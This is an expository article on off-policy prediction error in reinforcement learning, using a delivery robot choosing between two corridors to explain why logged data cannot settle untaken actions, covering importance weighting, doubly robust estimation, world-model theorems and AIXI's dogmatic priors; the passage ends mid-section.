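# Off-policy prediction error in reinforcement learning agents

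## What a world model predicts and what experience records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns from rewards how to act. Some agents plan by using a learned model of their surroundings to predict where each available action would lead, then taking the action with the best predicted result. Off-policy prediction error is the error in these predictions for actions the agent does not take. It is hard to detect because the agent's experience contains only the results of actions it took. It matters because the agent relies on these predictions when it decides to do something new.

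### The loop and its parts

At each step, an agent in some situation, called the state $s$, takes an action $a$. It then receives a reward $r$, a number for how good the outcome is, and enters the next state $s'$, where it acts again. The record of one step, $(s, a, r, s')$, is called a transition. In the simplest setting, the Markov decision process, the agent sees everything about the state that affects what comes next. Real agents often see less. For example, a robot's camera may show the corridor ahead but not what is around the corner.

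A policy is the rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each action, in any situation. The usual notation is $\pi(a \mid s)$. The value of a situation under a policy is the total future reward that the agent can expect from there, with later rewards discounted:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. This gives the agent a slight incentive to reach rewards sooner. A related quantity, the action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, is the expected total if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows the policy afterwards.

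*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) observes that researchers in video generation, robotics and reinforcement learning all build things they call world models without agreeing on what such a model is or what it should predict. For planning, it is enough to define a world model as a learned predictor $\hat{P}(s', r \mid s, a)$ that takes a situation and a candidate action and returns the probable outcome. The action has to be an input so that a planner can compare the outcomes of different actions. A video generator that continues a clip convincingly but offers no way to specify what the agent does cannot support this comparison.

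The planner does the comparing. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls the model descriptive because it approximates how the world changes under actions, and the planner normative because it chooses among actions according to an objective. This distinction helps in tracing a failure. A robot that takes a bad route may have had wrong predictions, or correct predictions and a badly chosen objective.

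The most thorough planner is forward search. It considers every possible sequence of actions and outcomes up to a fixed depth $d$ and adds up the predicted rewards along each path. The agent takes the first step of the best path, observes the new state, and plans again. The number of paths grows as $(|S| \times |A|)^d$, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, so ten states, two actions and a depth of five already give 3.2 million paths. Practical planners therefore sample. One common method draws random sequences of actions, scores each with the model and keeps the best. Some agents plan in advance by using the model to generate imaginary experience and training a policy on it.

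### A robot and two corridors

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels across an office building. On each trip it can go by corridor A or corridor B. The reward is 1 if the parcel arrives and 0 if it does not. After the trip the robot's log gains one line, with the corridor it took and whether the parcel arrived. The log contains nothing about how crowded the corridor was, although a crowd can block the robot, and nothing about the other corridor. With a column for each route, three lines of it would look like this:

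| Trip | Corridor taken | Parcel arrives by A | Parcel arrives by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | yes | no record |
| 2 | A | no | no record |
| 3 | B | no record | yes |

Half of the outcome cells stay empty however long the robot works, because it can't take both corridors on one trip.

Each trip is a single choice with a single reward at the end, so the value of a corridor is the probability that a parcel sent through it arrives. The robot's world model consists of two estimates of these probabilities, $\hat{p}_A$ and $\hat{p}_B$, and its planner picks the corridor with the larger one. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.8 for A and 0.9 for B, but the robot picks A because its estimate for B is only 0.6. Its regret is the true value of the best action minus the true value of the action it chose, which is 0.1.

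### Three questions about a route

The robot is about to set out, and its policy sends it down corridor A. Someone could put three questions to it that sound much alike:

1. What will happen on the route I am taking?
2. What would happen if I took the other route?
3. What would have happened on that past trip, with the same crowd in the corridor, had I gone the other way?

A prediction about the route an agent is taking is on-policy, and the trip itself tests it. If the model gives each parcel a 0.95 chance of arriving and a third go missing, the error will soon be visible in the log.

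When an agent takes corridor A, a prediction about what would happen in corridor B is off-policy. The trip down A does not test that prediction, and a log of such trips cannot show whether it is correct, because buildings that differ only in corridor B would produce the same log.

The question about the past trip is counterfactual in the strict sense, and it asks for more than an off-policy prediction does. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, make the difference exact. They write the next state as a fixed function of the state, the action and a noise term, $s' = f(s, a, u)$, where $u$ stands for everything in the environment that is left to chance. In the robot's case $u$ is the crowd. An ordinary world model predicts over fresh draws of $u$. A counterfactual world model starts from a transition $o$ that has already happened, works out which values of $u$ could have produced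 it, and applies $f$ again with those values and a different action:

$$p(s' \mid s, a, o) = \int p(u \mid o)\, \mathbf{1}\left[s' = f(s, a, u)\right] du$$

Kim and colleagues liken the relation between the two kinds of model to that between generating something and editing it.

A world model can answer off-policy questions perfectly and still leave counterfactual ones open. Suppose long trials have established that each corridor delivers half of its parcels. In one building, crowds fill both corridors on half of the days and neither corridor on the rest. In another, there is always a crowd in exactly one corridor, each equally often. The robot cannot see the crowd before it sets out. Yesterday it took A and the parcel did not arrive. B would also have failed in the first building, but it would certainly have worked in the second. Yet the correct prediction for B on a fresh trip is one half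 in both buildings. Kim and colleagues grant that several functions $f$ can fit the same decision process. This does no harm for their purpose, because they use counterfactual results only as a baseline to separate an action's effect from luck when they update a policy. They show that any of the fitting functions keeps that update unbiased.

Before the robot moves, its planner needs a prediction for corridor A and another for corridor B. Whichever corridor it then picks, the prediction for the other one was off-policy. Planning doesn't require knowing what yesterday's crowd would have done in the other corridor, because tomorrow's crowd will be a new one. That counterfactual question comes up only after a trip, in assigning credit or blame.

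The literature uses "counterfactual" loosely. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) use "counterfactual queries" to mean "what if" questions about courses of action that differ from those in the data, which are off-policy questions in the terms above. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the word for what the next state would have been under action $a$, given that the demonstrator chose $a'$, which is closer to the strict sense. This version takes account of the demonstrator's choice, which is informative if, for example, a human operator steered the robot into A because she had seen a crowd in B.

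### Learning online and learning from a fixed log

An empty cell in the table matters more when the agent cannot try the action. Levine and colleagues distinguish several training arrangements. In the simplest form of online learning, the current policy collects experience and the algorithm updates the policy on it. Many systems also keep old transitions in a buffer, so the agent continues to learn from what its earlier policies did. In offline learning, the agent learns only from a fixed log produced by some behaviour policy, which the people training the agent may not know. It has no contact with the environment until training is over.

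(The word "off-policy" has a second use here. An off-policy algorithm is one that can learn from transitions collected by a policy other than the current one. Being able to use such data is no guarantee of good predictions about actions that the data lacks.)

If a robot learns only from last year's log, and the log has no trips through corridor B, more training on it will not improve the robot's estimate for B. A robot that learns online can check its estimate by taking B, but it may never do so. If it always takes the corridor with the higher estimate, it will keep taking A for as long as its estimate for B is too low, and the new trips in its log will add no information about B.

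People accept fixed logs because trying things can be dangerous or expensive. Levine and colleagues give the example of medical treatment, where the log contains patient histories, the actions are the physicians' decisions, and letting a half-trained policy treat patients would be unacceptable. They also cite sales dialogue, where each trial takes up a person's time. In robotics, people often use logs because data from one skill can be reused to learn the next.

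A 2011 result by Ross and colleagues, which Levine and colleagues use as an illustration, gives a rough measure of what an agent loses by learning only from a log. A learner copies an expert from a log in which every state carries the correct action, and it errs at a rate $\epsilon$ on states like those in the log. Over a task of $H$ steps, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes is $C + H^2\epsilon$, where $C$ is a constant. If the learner can instead act for itself and receive the correct action for each state it reaches, the bound falls to $C + H\epsilon$. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the terms that grow with $H$ are 10 and 0.1. The gap arises because one mistake can take the learner into states that the log does not contain, where the error rate $\epsilon$ no longer holds and further mistakes follow. This is a lenient case because the log supplies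 the correct action for every state in it, so the gap comes entirely from poor coverage, meaning how seldom the data contains the situations and actions that will come up later.

### Agents with a model and agents without one

Everything so far has assumed an agent that predicts outcomes and then plans, which the field calls model-based. A model-free agent skips the prediction of outcomes and learns action values directly. The best-known method is Q-learning, which adjusts its estimate after each transition:

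$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which combines the reward just received with the estimated value of the best next action. The agent takes the action with the highest $Q$.

Murphy notes that model-free methods can need a great many interactions before they find a good policy. A world model also remains useful when the goal changes. If the building manager decides that noise in corridor B now counts against the robot, a model-based robot whose model already predicts the noise can change its reward and plan again, while a model-free one has to relearn its action values. Murphy also cites a proof that an agent able to learn a policy for any multi-step goal must implicitly be learning a world model, so the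 two approaches are not fully separate.

An agent can't escape off-policy error by doing without a model, because choosing the action with the highest $Q$ requires a score for every action, taken or not. In Q-learning, untaken actions also affect training through the maximum over $a'$. Suppose corridor A ends at a lift and a ramp, and the robot has only ever used the lift. When it updates its estimate for A, it uses the higher of its estimates for the lift and the ramp. If the estimate for the ramp is too high, no recorded trip will correct it, and the error passes into the value of A, even if the robot has used A hundreds of times. A variant called SARSA replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent took next. This keeps the ramp out of the update, but the result is the value of what the robot already does. Deciding whether the ramp would be better still requires an estimate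 for the ramp.

### What training rewards and what planning needs

A world model is trained to be accurate on the recorded actions, but planning requires accuracy on every candidate action. The standard training loss in Murphy is the average of $-\log \hat{P}(s', r \mid s, a)$ over recorded transitions, so an action that never occurs in the record adds nothing to it. If the robot's log holds 950 trips through A and 50 through B, the predictions for A carry 95 per cent of the weight, and a serious error about B barely changes the average. The planner compares $\hat{p}_A$ with $\hat{p}_B$ without these weights, so an error in either can reverse the choice. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) treats this as part of a wider objective mismatch, in which the model is trained for one-step prediction but what matters is how well the agent acts. *Closing the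 Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) points out that in systems that learn from demonstrations, the model trains on what experts did, while the planner selects actions purely to improve its objective, whether or not an expert would have taken them. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) reports that when a planner proposes candidates that were rare in training, the predictions become unreliable, and so do the scores the planner uses to rank candidates.

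## Why the data cannot settle what an untaken action would have done

A log of trips through corridor A, however long, cannot show what would happen in corridor B. The proof is short and needs only the rule for multiplying probabilities.

### One log, two buildings

Suppose the delivery robot always takes corridor A, and two world models could explain its log. In both models, a parcel sent through A arrives with probability 0.8. In the safe model, a parcel sent through corridor B arrives with probability 0.9. In the blocked model, a locked door closes B, so no parcel sent through it arrives.

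To compare the models, work out how probable each of them makes the log. At each step the behaviour policy $\pi_b$, the policy that chose the recorded actions, contributes one factor and the model $M$ contributes another:

$$P(\text{log} \mid M) = \prod_{t} \pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)\; P_M(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Dividing the result for one model by the result for the other gives the likelihood ratio, the standard measure of how strongly data favours one hypothesis over another. The policy's factors cancel because the robot chooses its corridor in the same way whichever model is true. Only the predictions for recorded actions remain, and these are the same in both models. If 800 of 1,000 parcels arrive, the recorded outcomes have probability $0.8^{800} \times 0.2^{200}$ under both models, so the ratio is exactly 1. It would still be 1 after a million trips, so a Bayesian agent's relative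 confidence in the two models would not change from its prior.

A single trip through B would provide more evidence about which model is right than the million trips through A. A failed delivery would favour the blocked model by ten to one, and a successful one would rule it out.

Any learning procedure that uses only the log makes the same prediction about B in both buildings, so the prediction is wrong in at least one of them. If B leads to a loading bay with no other entrance, the log also contains nothing about what any action would do there.

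A model that ignores the action can fit a log of expert demonstrations equally well by predicting what usually happens next under the expert's policy. *AnyGoal* (2026), a study of world models trained on such demonstrations, shows formally that zero training error therefore does not mean a model has learned the effect of actions.

The choice of corridor must depend only on what the log records. The operator violated this condition when she steered the robot into A because she had seen a crowd in B that the log did not record.

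### Thin coverage and no coverage

If the robot takes B on 1 per cent of its trips, about 10 of every 1,000 trips use B. The standard error of an estimated success rate, roughly its typical distance from the true rate $p$, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for $n$ trips. After 1,000 trips, for a rate near one half, it is about 0.16 for B and 0.016 for A. To estimate B's rate as precisely as it now estimates A's, the robot would need about 99,000 trips at the same 1 per cent. Even ten arrivals in ten trips through B would not establish that its true rate is close to 1, because a corridor with a true rate of 0.74 produces that result about one time in twenty.

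At zero coverage, the formula has no data to use, and any rate from 0 to 1 fits the log. Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of one policy, the target policy, from data collected by another, the behaviour policy. Most methods require overlap, meaning that the behaviour policy must give some probability to every action the target policy might take. Where overlap fails, Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split the value into a part that the data can estimate and a part that it can only bound.

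Suppose a target policy chooses between corridors A and B by tossing a coin, but the log contains only trips through A, 80% of which succeed. Trips through A contribute $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ to the policy's value. Trips through B contribute between 0 and 0.5, because their success rate must lie between 0 and 1. The value is therefore between 0.4 and 0.9. Logging more trips through A would make the 0.4 more precise, but the interval would still be 0.5 wide.

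Video world models face the same limit. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, point out that coverage, rather than size, limits what more data from the same source can add. They also warn that retraining a video generator on its own imagined clips adds no evidence. A robot's model could generate a thousand trips through B, but each would only repeat what the model already predicts.

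### Reweighting the log

When coverage is thin but not zero, a statistician can compensate by giving more weight to the rare actions. This method, importance weighting, needs no world model. Write $\pi_1$ for the target policy and $\tau$ for a recorded sequence of $H$ steps. The probability of $\tau$ under either policy is a product of that policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The environment is the same in both cases, so its factors cancel when one probability is divided by the other:

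$$\rho_{1:H} = \frac{P(\tau \mid \pi_1)}{P(\tau \mid \pi_b)} = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi_1(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The estimated value of $\pi_1$ is the average, over all recorded sequences, of the weight $\rho_{1:H}$ times the total discounted reward. Sequences that are more likely under $\pi_1$ than under $\pi_b$ count for more, by exactly the factor that makes the estimate correct on average.

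Suppose someone wants the value of always taking B, and the robot took B on 1 per cent of its trips. Each recorded trip through B has a weight of $1/0.01 = 100$, and each trip through A has a weight of 0. If 10 of 1,000 trips went through B and 9 of those parcels arrived, the estimate is $9 \times 100 / 1{,}000 = 0.9$. If 13 trips had gone through B by chance and 12 parcels had arrived, the estimate would be 1.2, which is impossible for a probability. A common variant divides the estimate by the average weight, which gives 12/13 here but introduces a small bias.

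At zero coverage, the weight for B would be 1 divided by 0, but the calculation never uses it because the log contains no trips through B. Every recorded trip has a weight of 0, so the estimate for B is 0 in both the safe building and the blocked one.

Long sequences cause trouble even when every action has good coverage, because the weights multiply. If a route has 20 junctions and the behaviour policy takes the wanted turn half the time at each, a recorded run matches the whole route with probability $(1/2)^{20}$, or about one in a million. A matching run has a weight of $2^{20}$, and all the others have a weight of 0. An estimate from a million runs therefore depends on one or two of them, or on none. The weights grow more slowly when the policies are similar. If the behaviour policy took the wanted turn nine times in ten, about one run in eight would match.

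*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) notes that the variance of these estimates easily grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) cites a lower bound that is also exponential, under some added assumptions. Two well-known modifications are meant to slow this growth. One weights each reward only by the choices made up to that point, and the other replaces the long product with a ratio of how often the two policies visit each state and action. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) finds that neither is guaranteed to reduce variance in fixed-length tasks, but gives conditions under which both do.

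A world model can sometimes avoid the need for exponentially many runs. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) distinguishes trajectory coverage, where the log must contain the whole wanted sequence, from state-action coverage, where it need only contain each step of that sequence somewhere. If every turn on the 20-junction route leads to the next junction, each turn appears in about half of the runs. A model that learns where each turn leads can then combine pieces of different runs.

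This advantage depends on what the model learns to predict. Jiang considers models trained only to predict the rewards that follow a recorded sequence of actions, a method associated with the game-playing program MuZero. In his example, the log records random choices between two actions, left and right. A wrong model predicts a reward of 100 for the sequence that goes right at every step, when the true reward is 0, but is correct about every other sequence. Although the log has good state-action coverage, only a run that goes right at every step can reveal the error, and the chance of this in a run of $H$ steps is $(1/2)^H$.

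### Combining the weights with a model

An evaluator who has both a world model and a set of weights can use each to offset the weaknesses of the other. The doubly robust estimator does this. For a single choice, Jiang and Li give it as

$$\hat{V}_{\text{DR}} = \hat{V}(s) + \rho\,\big(r - \hat{R}(s,a)\big)$$

averaged over the recorded trips. Here $\hat{V}(s)$ is the model's prediction for the target policy, $\hat{R}(s,a)$ is its prediction for the action on record, and $r$ is the reward that followed. The model supplies a first estimate, and the weighted term corrects it by the amount the model got wrong. For longer sequences the same formula applies at each step, working back from the last.

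Suppose the robot's model predicts a success rate of 0.6 for B. If 9 of 10 trips through B arrive, the correction is $100 \times (9 - 6)/1{,}000 = 0.3$, which raises the estimate to 0.9. For the unlucky log with 12 arrivals from 13 trips, the estimate is now 1.02 instead of 1.2. The estimate varies less between logs because the large weights multiply the model's errors, which are usually smaller than the rewards.

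The estimator is called doubly robust because, when an evaluator has to estimate both the weights and the rewards, the result is correct in the long run if either set of estimates comes from a suitable family of functions. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls the method guided importance sampling, because the model guides the weighted estimate without replacing it. To reduce bias as well as variance, *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) adds an estimated value function to a method designed for tasks with no fixed end.

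Both chances fail when the log has no trips through B. The correction term is zero on every trip, so the estimate stays at the model's original 0.6 regardless of what is in the corridor. Khan and colleagues call the assumption that a model extrapolates correctly to actions missing from the log "strong and unverifiable".

A good model cannot remove the problem of long sequences. Jiang and Li prove a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimator when the evaluator assumes almost nothing about the environment. For each step, the bound adds the variance caused by chance in the environment, multiplied by the squared weight from the earlier steps and averaged over recorded sequences. With a perfect value estimate, the variance of the doubly robust method equals this bound. In their tests on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, the method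 was more accurate than weighting alone. The behaviour policy in those tests chose uniformly among three actions, so no action lacked coverage.

### Why a held-out test set does not help

Engineers usually check whether a model has memorised its training examples by measuring its error on data set aside from training. This test does not detect errors about untaken actions, because the same behaviour policy produced both sets of data. If an engineer sets aside 200 of the always-A robot's 1,000 trips, all 200 go through A, and the safe and blocked models get the same score on them. If the robot instead took B on 1 per cent of trips, the test set would have about two trips through B.

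A more useful test includes actions that the behaviour policy would not have chosen. *AnyGoal* proposes testing on familiar states and familiar actions in combinations that the expert never produced. A model that ignores the action cannot pass this test if the action affects what comes next. *Do Occupancy World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) applies a similar idea to driving models that predict which parts of the space around a car will be occupied. Such a model may guess the car's path from the scene instead of following the path it receives as input, and ordinary validation drives may resemble the training drives too closely to reveal this. The benchmark adds alternative paths to 150 recorded scenes. These paths range from common to well outside the training data, with 450 samples in each of three groups. The car drove only one path through each scene, so the correct answers for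 the others have to be constructed, and the test's reliability depends on the assumptions used, such as how other drivers would have reacted.

Realistic output cannot replace such a test. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues describe a robot arm whose world model produced a sharp video of the arm reaching its target, but the chosen action failed in reality. Another model produced a video of a blurred arm, yet the planner using it chose the best action available. Across their tests, video quality did not indicate which decisions were good.

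An inaccurate model can still lead to the right choice if its errors are similar for every option. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) shows that ranking two policies depends on the difference between the model's errors about them. If the robot's model underestimates both corridors by 0.3, it predicts 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, and the robot correctly takes B. But data on A cannot show whether the model's error for B is the same. The paper's method uses the model only to decide which comparisons to make first, and eliminates a policy only on the basis of real outcomes.

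### What could carry knowledge across

People can often predict correctly what would happen if they did something they have never done, because they know things that their record of past choices does not contain. A world model can use such knowledge too, usually as an assumption about how untaken actions resemble taken ones.

Khan and colleagues work out the case of smoothness, the assumption that similar situations have similar outcomes. In their version, the expected outcome $\mu$ of an action can change by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between two situations:

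$$|\mu(x_1) - \mu(x_2)| \le L\, d(x_1, x_2)$$

Suppose the robot has used corridor B only for parcels of up to 5 kg, and at 5 kg its success rate is 0.9. If the rate changes by at most $L = 0.05$ per kilogram, then at 8 kg it lies between 0.75 and 1. If $L$ is 0.2, the lower limit falls to 0.3, and if $L$ is 0.3 or more, any rate from 0 to 1 is again consistent with the log. The recorded trips can show that a proposed $L$ is too small, if the rate already varies faster than that below 5 kg, but not that it is large enough, because a ramp in the corridor might give way at 6 kg. Khan and colleagues suggest trying several values of $L$ to see how much a conclusion depends on it.

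Physical law is a stronger assumption. The same mechanics should hold in corridors A and B, so a robot that has learned in A how its wheels grip the floor can predict its stopping distance in B before its first visit. This works when the model has learned the law and the new case differs only in ways that the law covers. Even with a perfect model of mechanics, the robot could not predict that someone had locked a door. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues also note that a model may instead learn correlations that hold in its training data and fail elsewhere.

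Knowing the causal structure can help in a similar way. An engineer who knows that one switch controls the doors in both corridors can infer from an open door in A that the door in B is also open. But the engineer could not learn this from the log of trips through A, which would look the same if the doors had separate switches. Richens and Everitt (2024) make the general point in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that a correlation between two quantities does not usually show which one causes the other, unless someone intervenes or makes further assumptions.

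The assumptions can still be reasonable, and there may be excellent evidence for them in floor plans, physics textbooks or trials with other robots. But that evidence has to come from outside the log, and if it is wrong, checking the log will not expose the error.

### Competent agents and the models they contain

There is a serious argument that capable agents do not have this problem, because an agent that succeeds at enough different tasks must already have an accurate model of its world, including the parts that bear on actions it seldom takes. Two theorems support this view, one of which is the proof that Murphy cites.

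Richens and Everitt (2024) study agents that cope with changes in their environment, such as a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had some treatment and who must make good decisions there without trial and error. They prove that if an agent has low regret under a sufficiently wide range of such changes, its policies determine an approximate causal model of the environment. The error in that model shrinks to zero as the regret does. The range must include every local change to each variable and every random mixture of such changes. The theorem also covers only decisions that do not affect the reward by changing the environment, such as a diagnosis. That excludes the Markov decision processes of ordinary reinforcement learning, though Richens and Everitt expect the proof to extend to decisions that do. They also state that no agent can learn a causal model that its training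 data does not identify.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that act over many steps. Their environment is finite and fully visible to the agent, its rules don't change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent receives goals made up of as many as $n$ sub-goals in sequence. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, where $\delta$ is its failure rate. From the agent's choices alone, it is then possible to recover an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

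$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The recovery works like a series of bets. In each one, the robot gets a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can press a left button and then have at most $k$ of its next trips through corridor B succeed, or press a right button and then have more than $k$ succeed. A competent robot presses the button for the more likely result. As $k$ rises, it switches from right to left at about the expected number of successes, which reveals B's success rate.

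With $n = 101$ and a failure rate of 0.1, the error bound for a transition of probability 0.9 is 0.045. For a transition of probability 0.01 it is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so an estimate of zero would fall within the bound. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents may not learn rare transitions. A one-in-a-hundred chance of falling down a stairwell would be such a transition. They also prove that the choices of an agent that considers only the immediate result of its next action give no information about the transition probabilities.

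Both theorems assume competence and derive a model from it. They do not explain how an agent that has only taken A could become competent at goals that involve B, and the example of the two buildings shows that the agent's log cannot guarantee such competence. If the robot is offered the bet with $k$ set to half the number of trips, the right button is almost certain to win in the safe building, and the left button always wins in the blocked building. The robot has the same log and presses the same button in both buildings, so it almost always loses in one of them.

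An agent that knew nothing about B could win half the time in either building by tossing a coin. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they see only in part. For agents that choose at random, the proof requires a failure rate below one half, which is just low enough to exclude the coin-tosser.

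Cifuentes also sets out the goals used in the original proof, which require the agent to take the action in question $n$ times. An agent that meets the condition for B can therefore go through B repeatedly and bet well on the results. It might have this ability before its first visit if it had inferred the right success rate from a floor plan. But nobody could confirm that it met the condition without knowing B's success rate or sending the agent through B.

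The experiment that accompanies the 2025 theorem does not test untaken actions either, because Richens and colleagues trained their agents on data from a random policy, which tries every action. The environment was also random, with 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered models were accurate on average even though the agents failed completely at some goals. Richens and colleagues conclude that "some amount of online learning will be necessary" in domains where an agent cannot learn a good model beforehand.

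Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on its current state and goal will fall short of any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using goals that isolate each one. When an agent passes, this can bound the error much more tightly than the 2025 theorem does. In a test with $n = 100$, the bound was 0.67 per cent rather than 5.31 per cent.

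Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions in a maze of 625 states, and the agent found near-optimal routes to them. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, the agent often got stuck in loops. But certifying a transition requires its true probability, or a reliable estimate of it, from a simulator, logged data or a targeted trial. The robot's log provides no such estimate for a corridor the robot has never entered, and Lu and colleagues make no claim about transitions they cannot certify.

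## What a Bayesian agent learns about its own policy and not about others

A robot may predict corridor B poorly because its model is too simple, its computer too slow or its log too short. Theorists remove these limits by studying an idealised agent that has unlimited computing power, considers every environment that a program could describe, and never stops collecting data. Any error that remains in such an agent comes from the data itself. The best-known example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000.

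### A weighted mixture of environments

A Bayesian agent starts with a set of hypotheses and a prior, which is the probability it gives to each of them before it sees any data. For AIXI, each hypothesis is an environment $\nu$, a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward after any history of actions and results. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, writes the agent's overall prediction as a weighted mixture of these:

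$$\xi(e_{<t} \parallel a_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\; \nu(e_{<t} \parallel a_{<t})$$

Here $a_{<t}$ stands for the actions before step $t$, $e_{<t}$ for the observations and rewards that followed them, $\mathcal{M}$ for the set of environments and $w(\nu)$ for the prior weight of each. The double bar means that actions are inputs. The mixture predicts what follows from them but gives them no probability, unlike the mixture in agents that also predict their own behaviour. After each step, the agent multiplies every environment's weight by the probability that environment gave to the latest result, then rescales the weights to get the posterior.

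AIXI's hypothesis set contains every computable environment, and its prior gives each environment $\nu$ a weight proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\nu$. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. These lengths depend on the universal Turing machine (the reference computer) that runs the programs, much as the length of a real program depends on the programming language.

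The agent follows the policy with the highest value under the mixture. In this theory, a policy gives an action for every possible history. This includes the agent's responses to future evidence, so an agent can learn all its life while following a single policy. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and value is a weighted average of future rewards instead of a sum, so the best possible value is 1. No program can compute AIXI's choices exactly, so AIXI is useful as a limiting case and not as a design.

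### Why predictions about its own policy converge

Suppose the true environment $\mu$ is one of those in the mixture. Leike proves that for any policy $\pi$ and any history $h_{<t}$ that $\pi$ produces in $\mu$,

$$V_{\xi}^{\pi}(h_{<t}) - V_{\mu}^{\pi}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

with probability 1. The agent's estimate of how well its own policy will do converges to the truth.

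The proof starts with the mixture, which includes the true environment $\mu$ with weight $w(\mu)$ and so gives every history at least $w(\mu)$ times its true probability. If the prior weight is 1/1,024, the mixture underestimates a history's probability by at most a factor of 1,024. Measured in bits, as is usual in information theory, the expected total shortfall of the mixture's predictions from the true ones over the agent's whole life is therefore at most $\log_2 1{,}024 = 10$ bits. Because this total is finite, the agent cannot keep making errors of the same size forever.

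That argument covers predictions of the next result, but value depends on the whole future. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 fills this gap. It applies when every event with probability zero under the agent's distribution also has probability zero under the true one, which the weight of $\mu$ guarantees here. As the data grow, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event over the entire future then shrinks to zero. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error in value is at most this difference. For example, if the agent's probabilities are within 0.01 of the truth for every future event, its value estimate is also within 0.01 of the true value.

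Hutter had proved a weaker version in 2005, in which the error goes to zero only on average over possible histories. Leike also extends the result to other ways of learning. An agent that plans with one model at a time, always the one that best balances fit and description length, has the same guarantee. An agent whose prior favours programs that run quickly has a weaker one. Its average error over time goes to zero if a reasonably fast program can predict the environment and the agent doesn't keep looking further and further ahead.

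### Where the argument stops

The theorem holds for every policy, including always taking corridor B, but the guarantee for each policy applies only to histories which that policy produces. It therefore doesn't ensure that a robot that always takes corridor A learns the value of B, because that robot's history contains no trips through B.

The limit on the error in value still holds for such a robot. Its error about always-B is at most the largest disagreement between the mixture and the truth about what trips through B would bring, given a record of trips through A. But nothing makes this disagreement shrink, because an environment that is right about A and wrong about B keeps its weight relative to the true one after every trip through A, just as the safe building and the blocked one could not be told apart from the log in the earlier example.

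Leike notes that this can limit the agent's performance, because the agent may underestimate a policy with a higher value than its own, never follow it, and so never discover the mistake. This can happen even when the agent predicts the reward it will receive exactly, and it can leave the agent badly wrong about the reward it could have had.

Overestimates are easier to correct. If the robot estimates that B succeeds 95 per cent of the time when the true figure is 60, it will choose B over A, and the results of those trips will correct the estimate. But an overestimate can survive if it isn't large enough to change the choice. If the robot puts B at 70 per cent when the true figure is 30, it still chooses A, which it puts at 80. This error does no harm as long as the robot uses the estimate only to choose a corridor, but it would matter to anyone who used the robot's posterior to judge whether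 a trip through B was safe.

### A trap that the agent never tests

The surviving errors can keep an agent on a poor policy. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct a "dogmatic prior" that keeps AIXI following any computable policy $\pi$, however poor, as long as the agent expects $\pi$ to earn more than a small amount.

Let $\pi$ be the policy of always taking corridor A, and let $\xi$ be an ordinary mixture of all computable environments. Leike and Hutter define a further environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. The first time the agent does anything else, the reward drops to 0 and stays there forever. They then form a new mixture with a small positive number $\varepsilon$:

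$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

The weights do not add up to 1, which the theory allows, and only their ratio matters here. Every environment in the original mixture still has a positive weight, so the convergence theorem applies to an agent with this prior.

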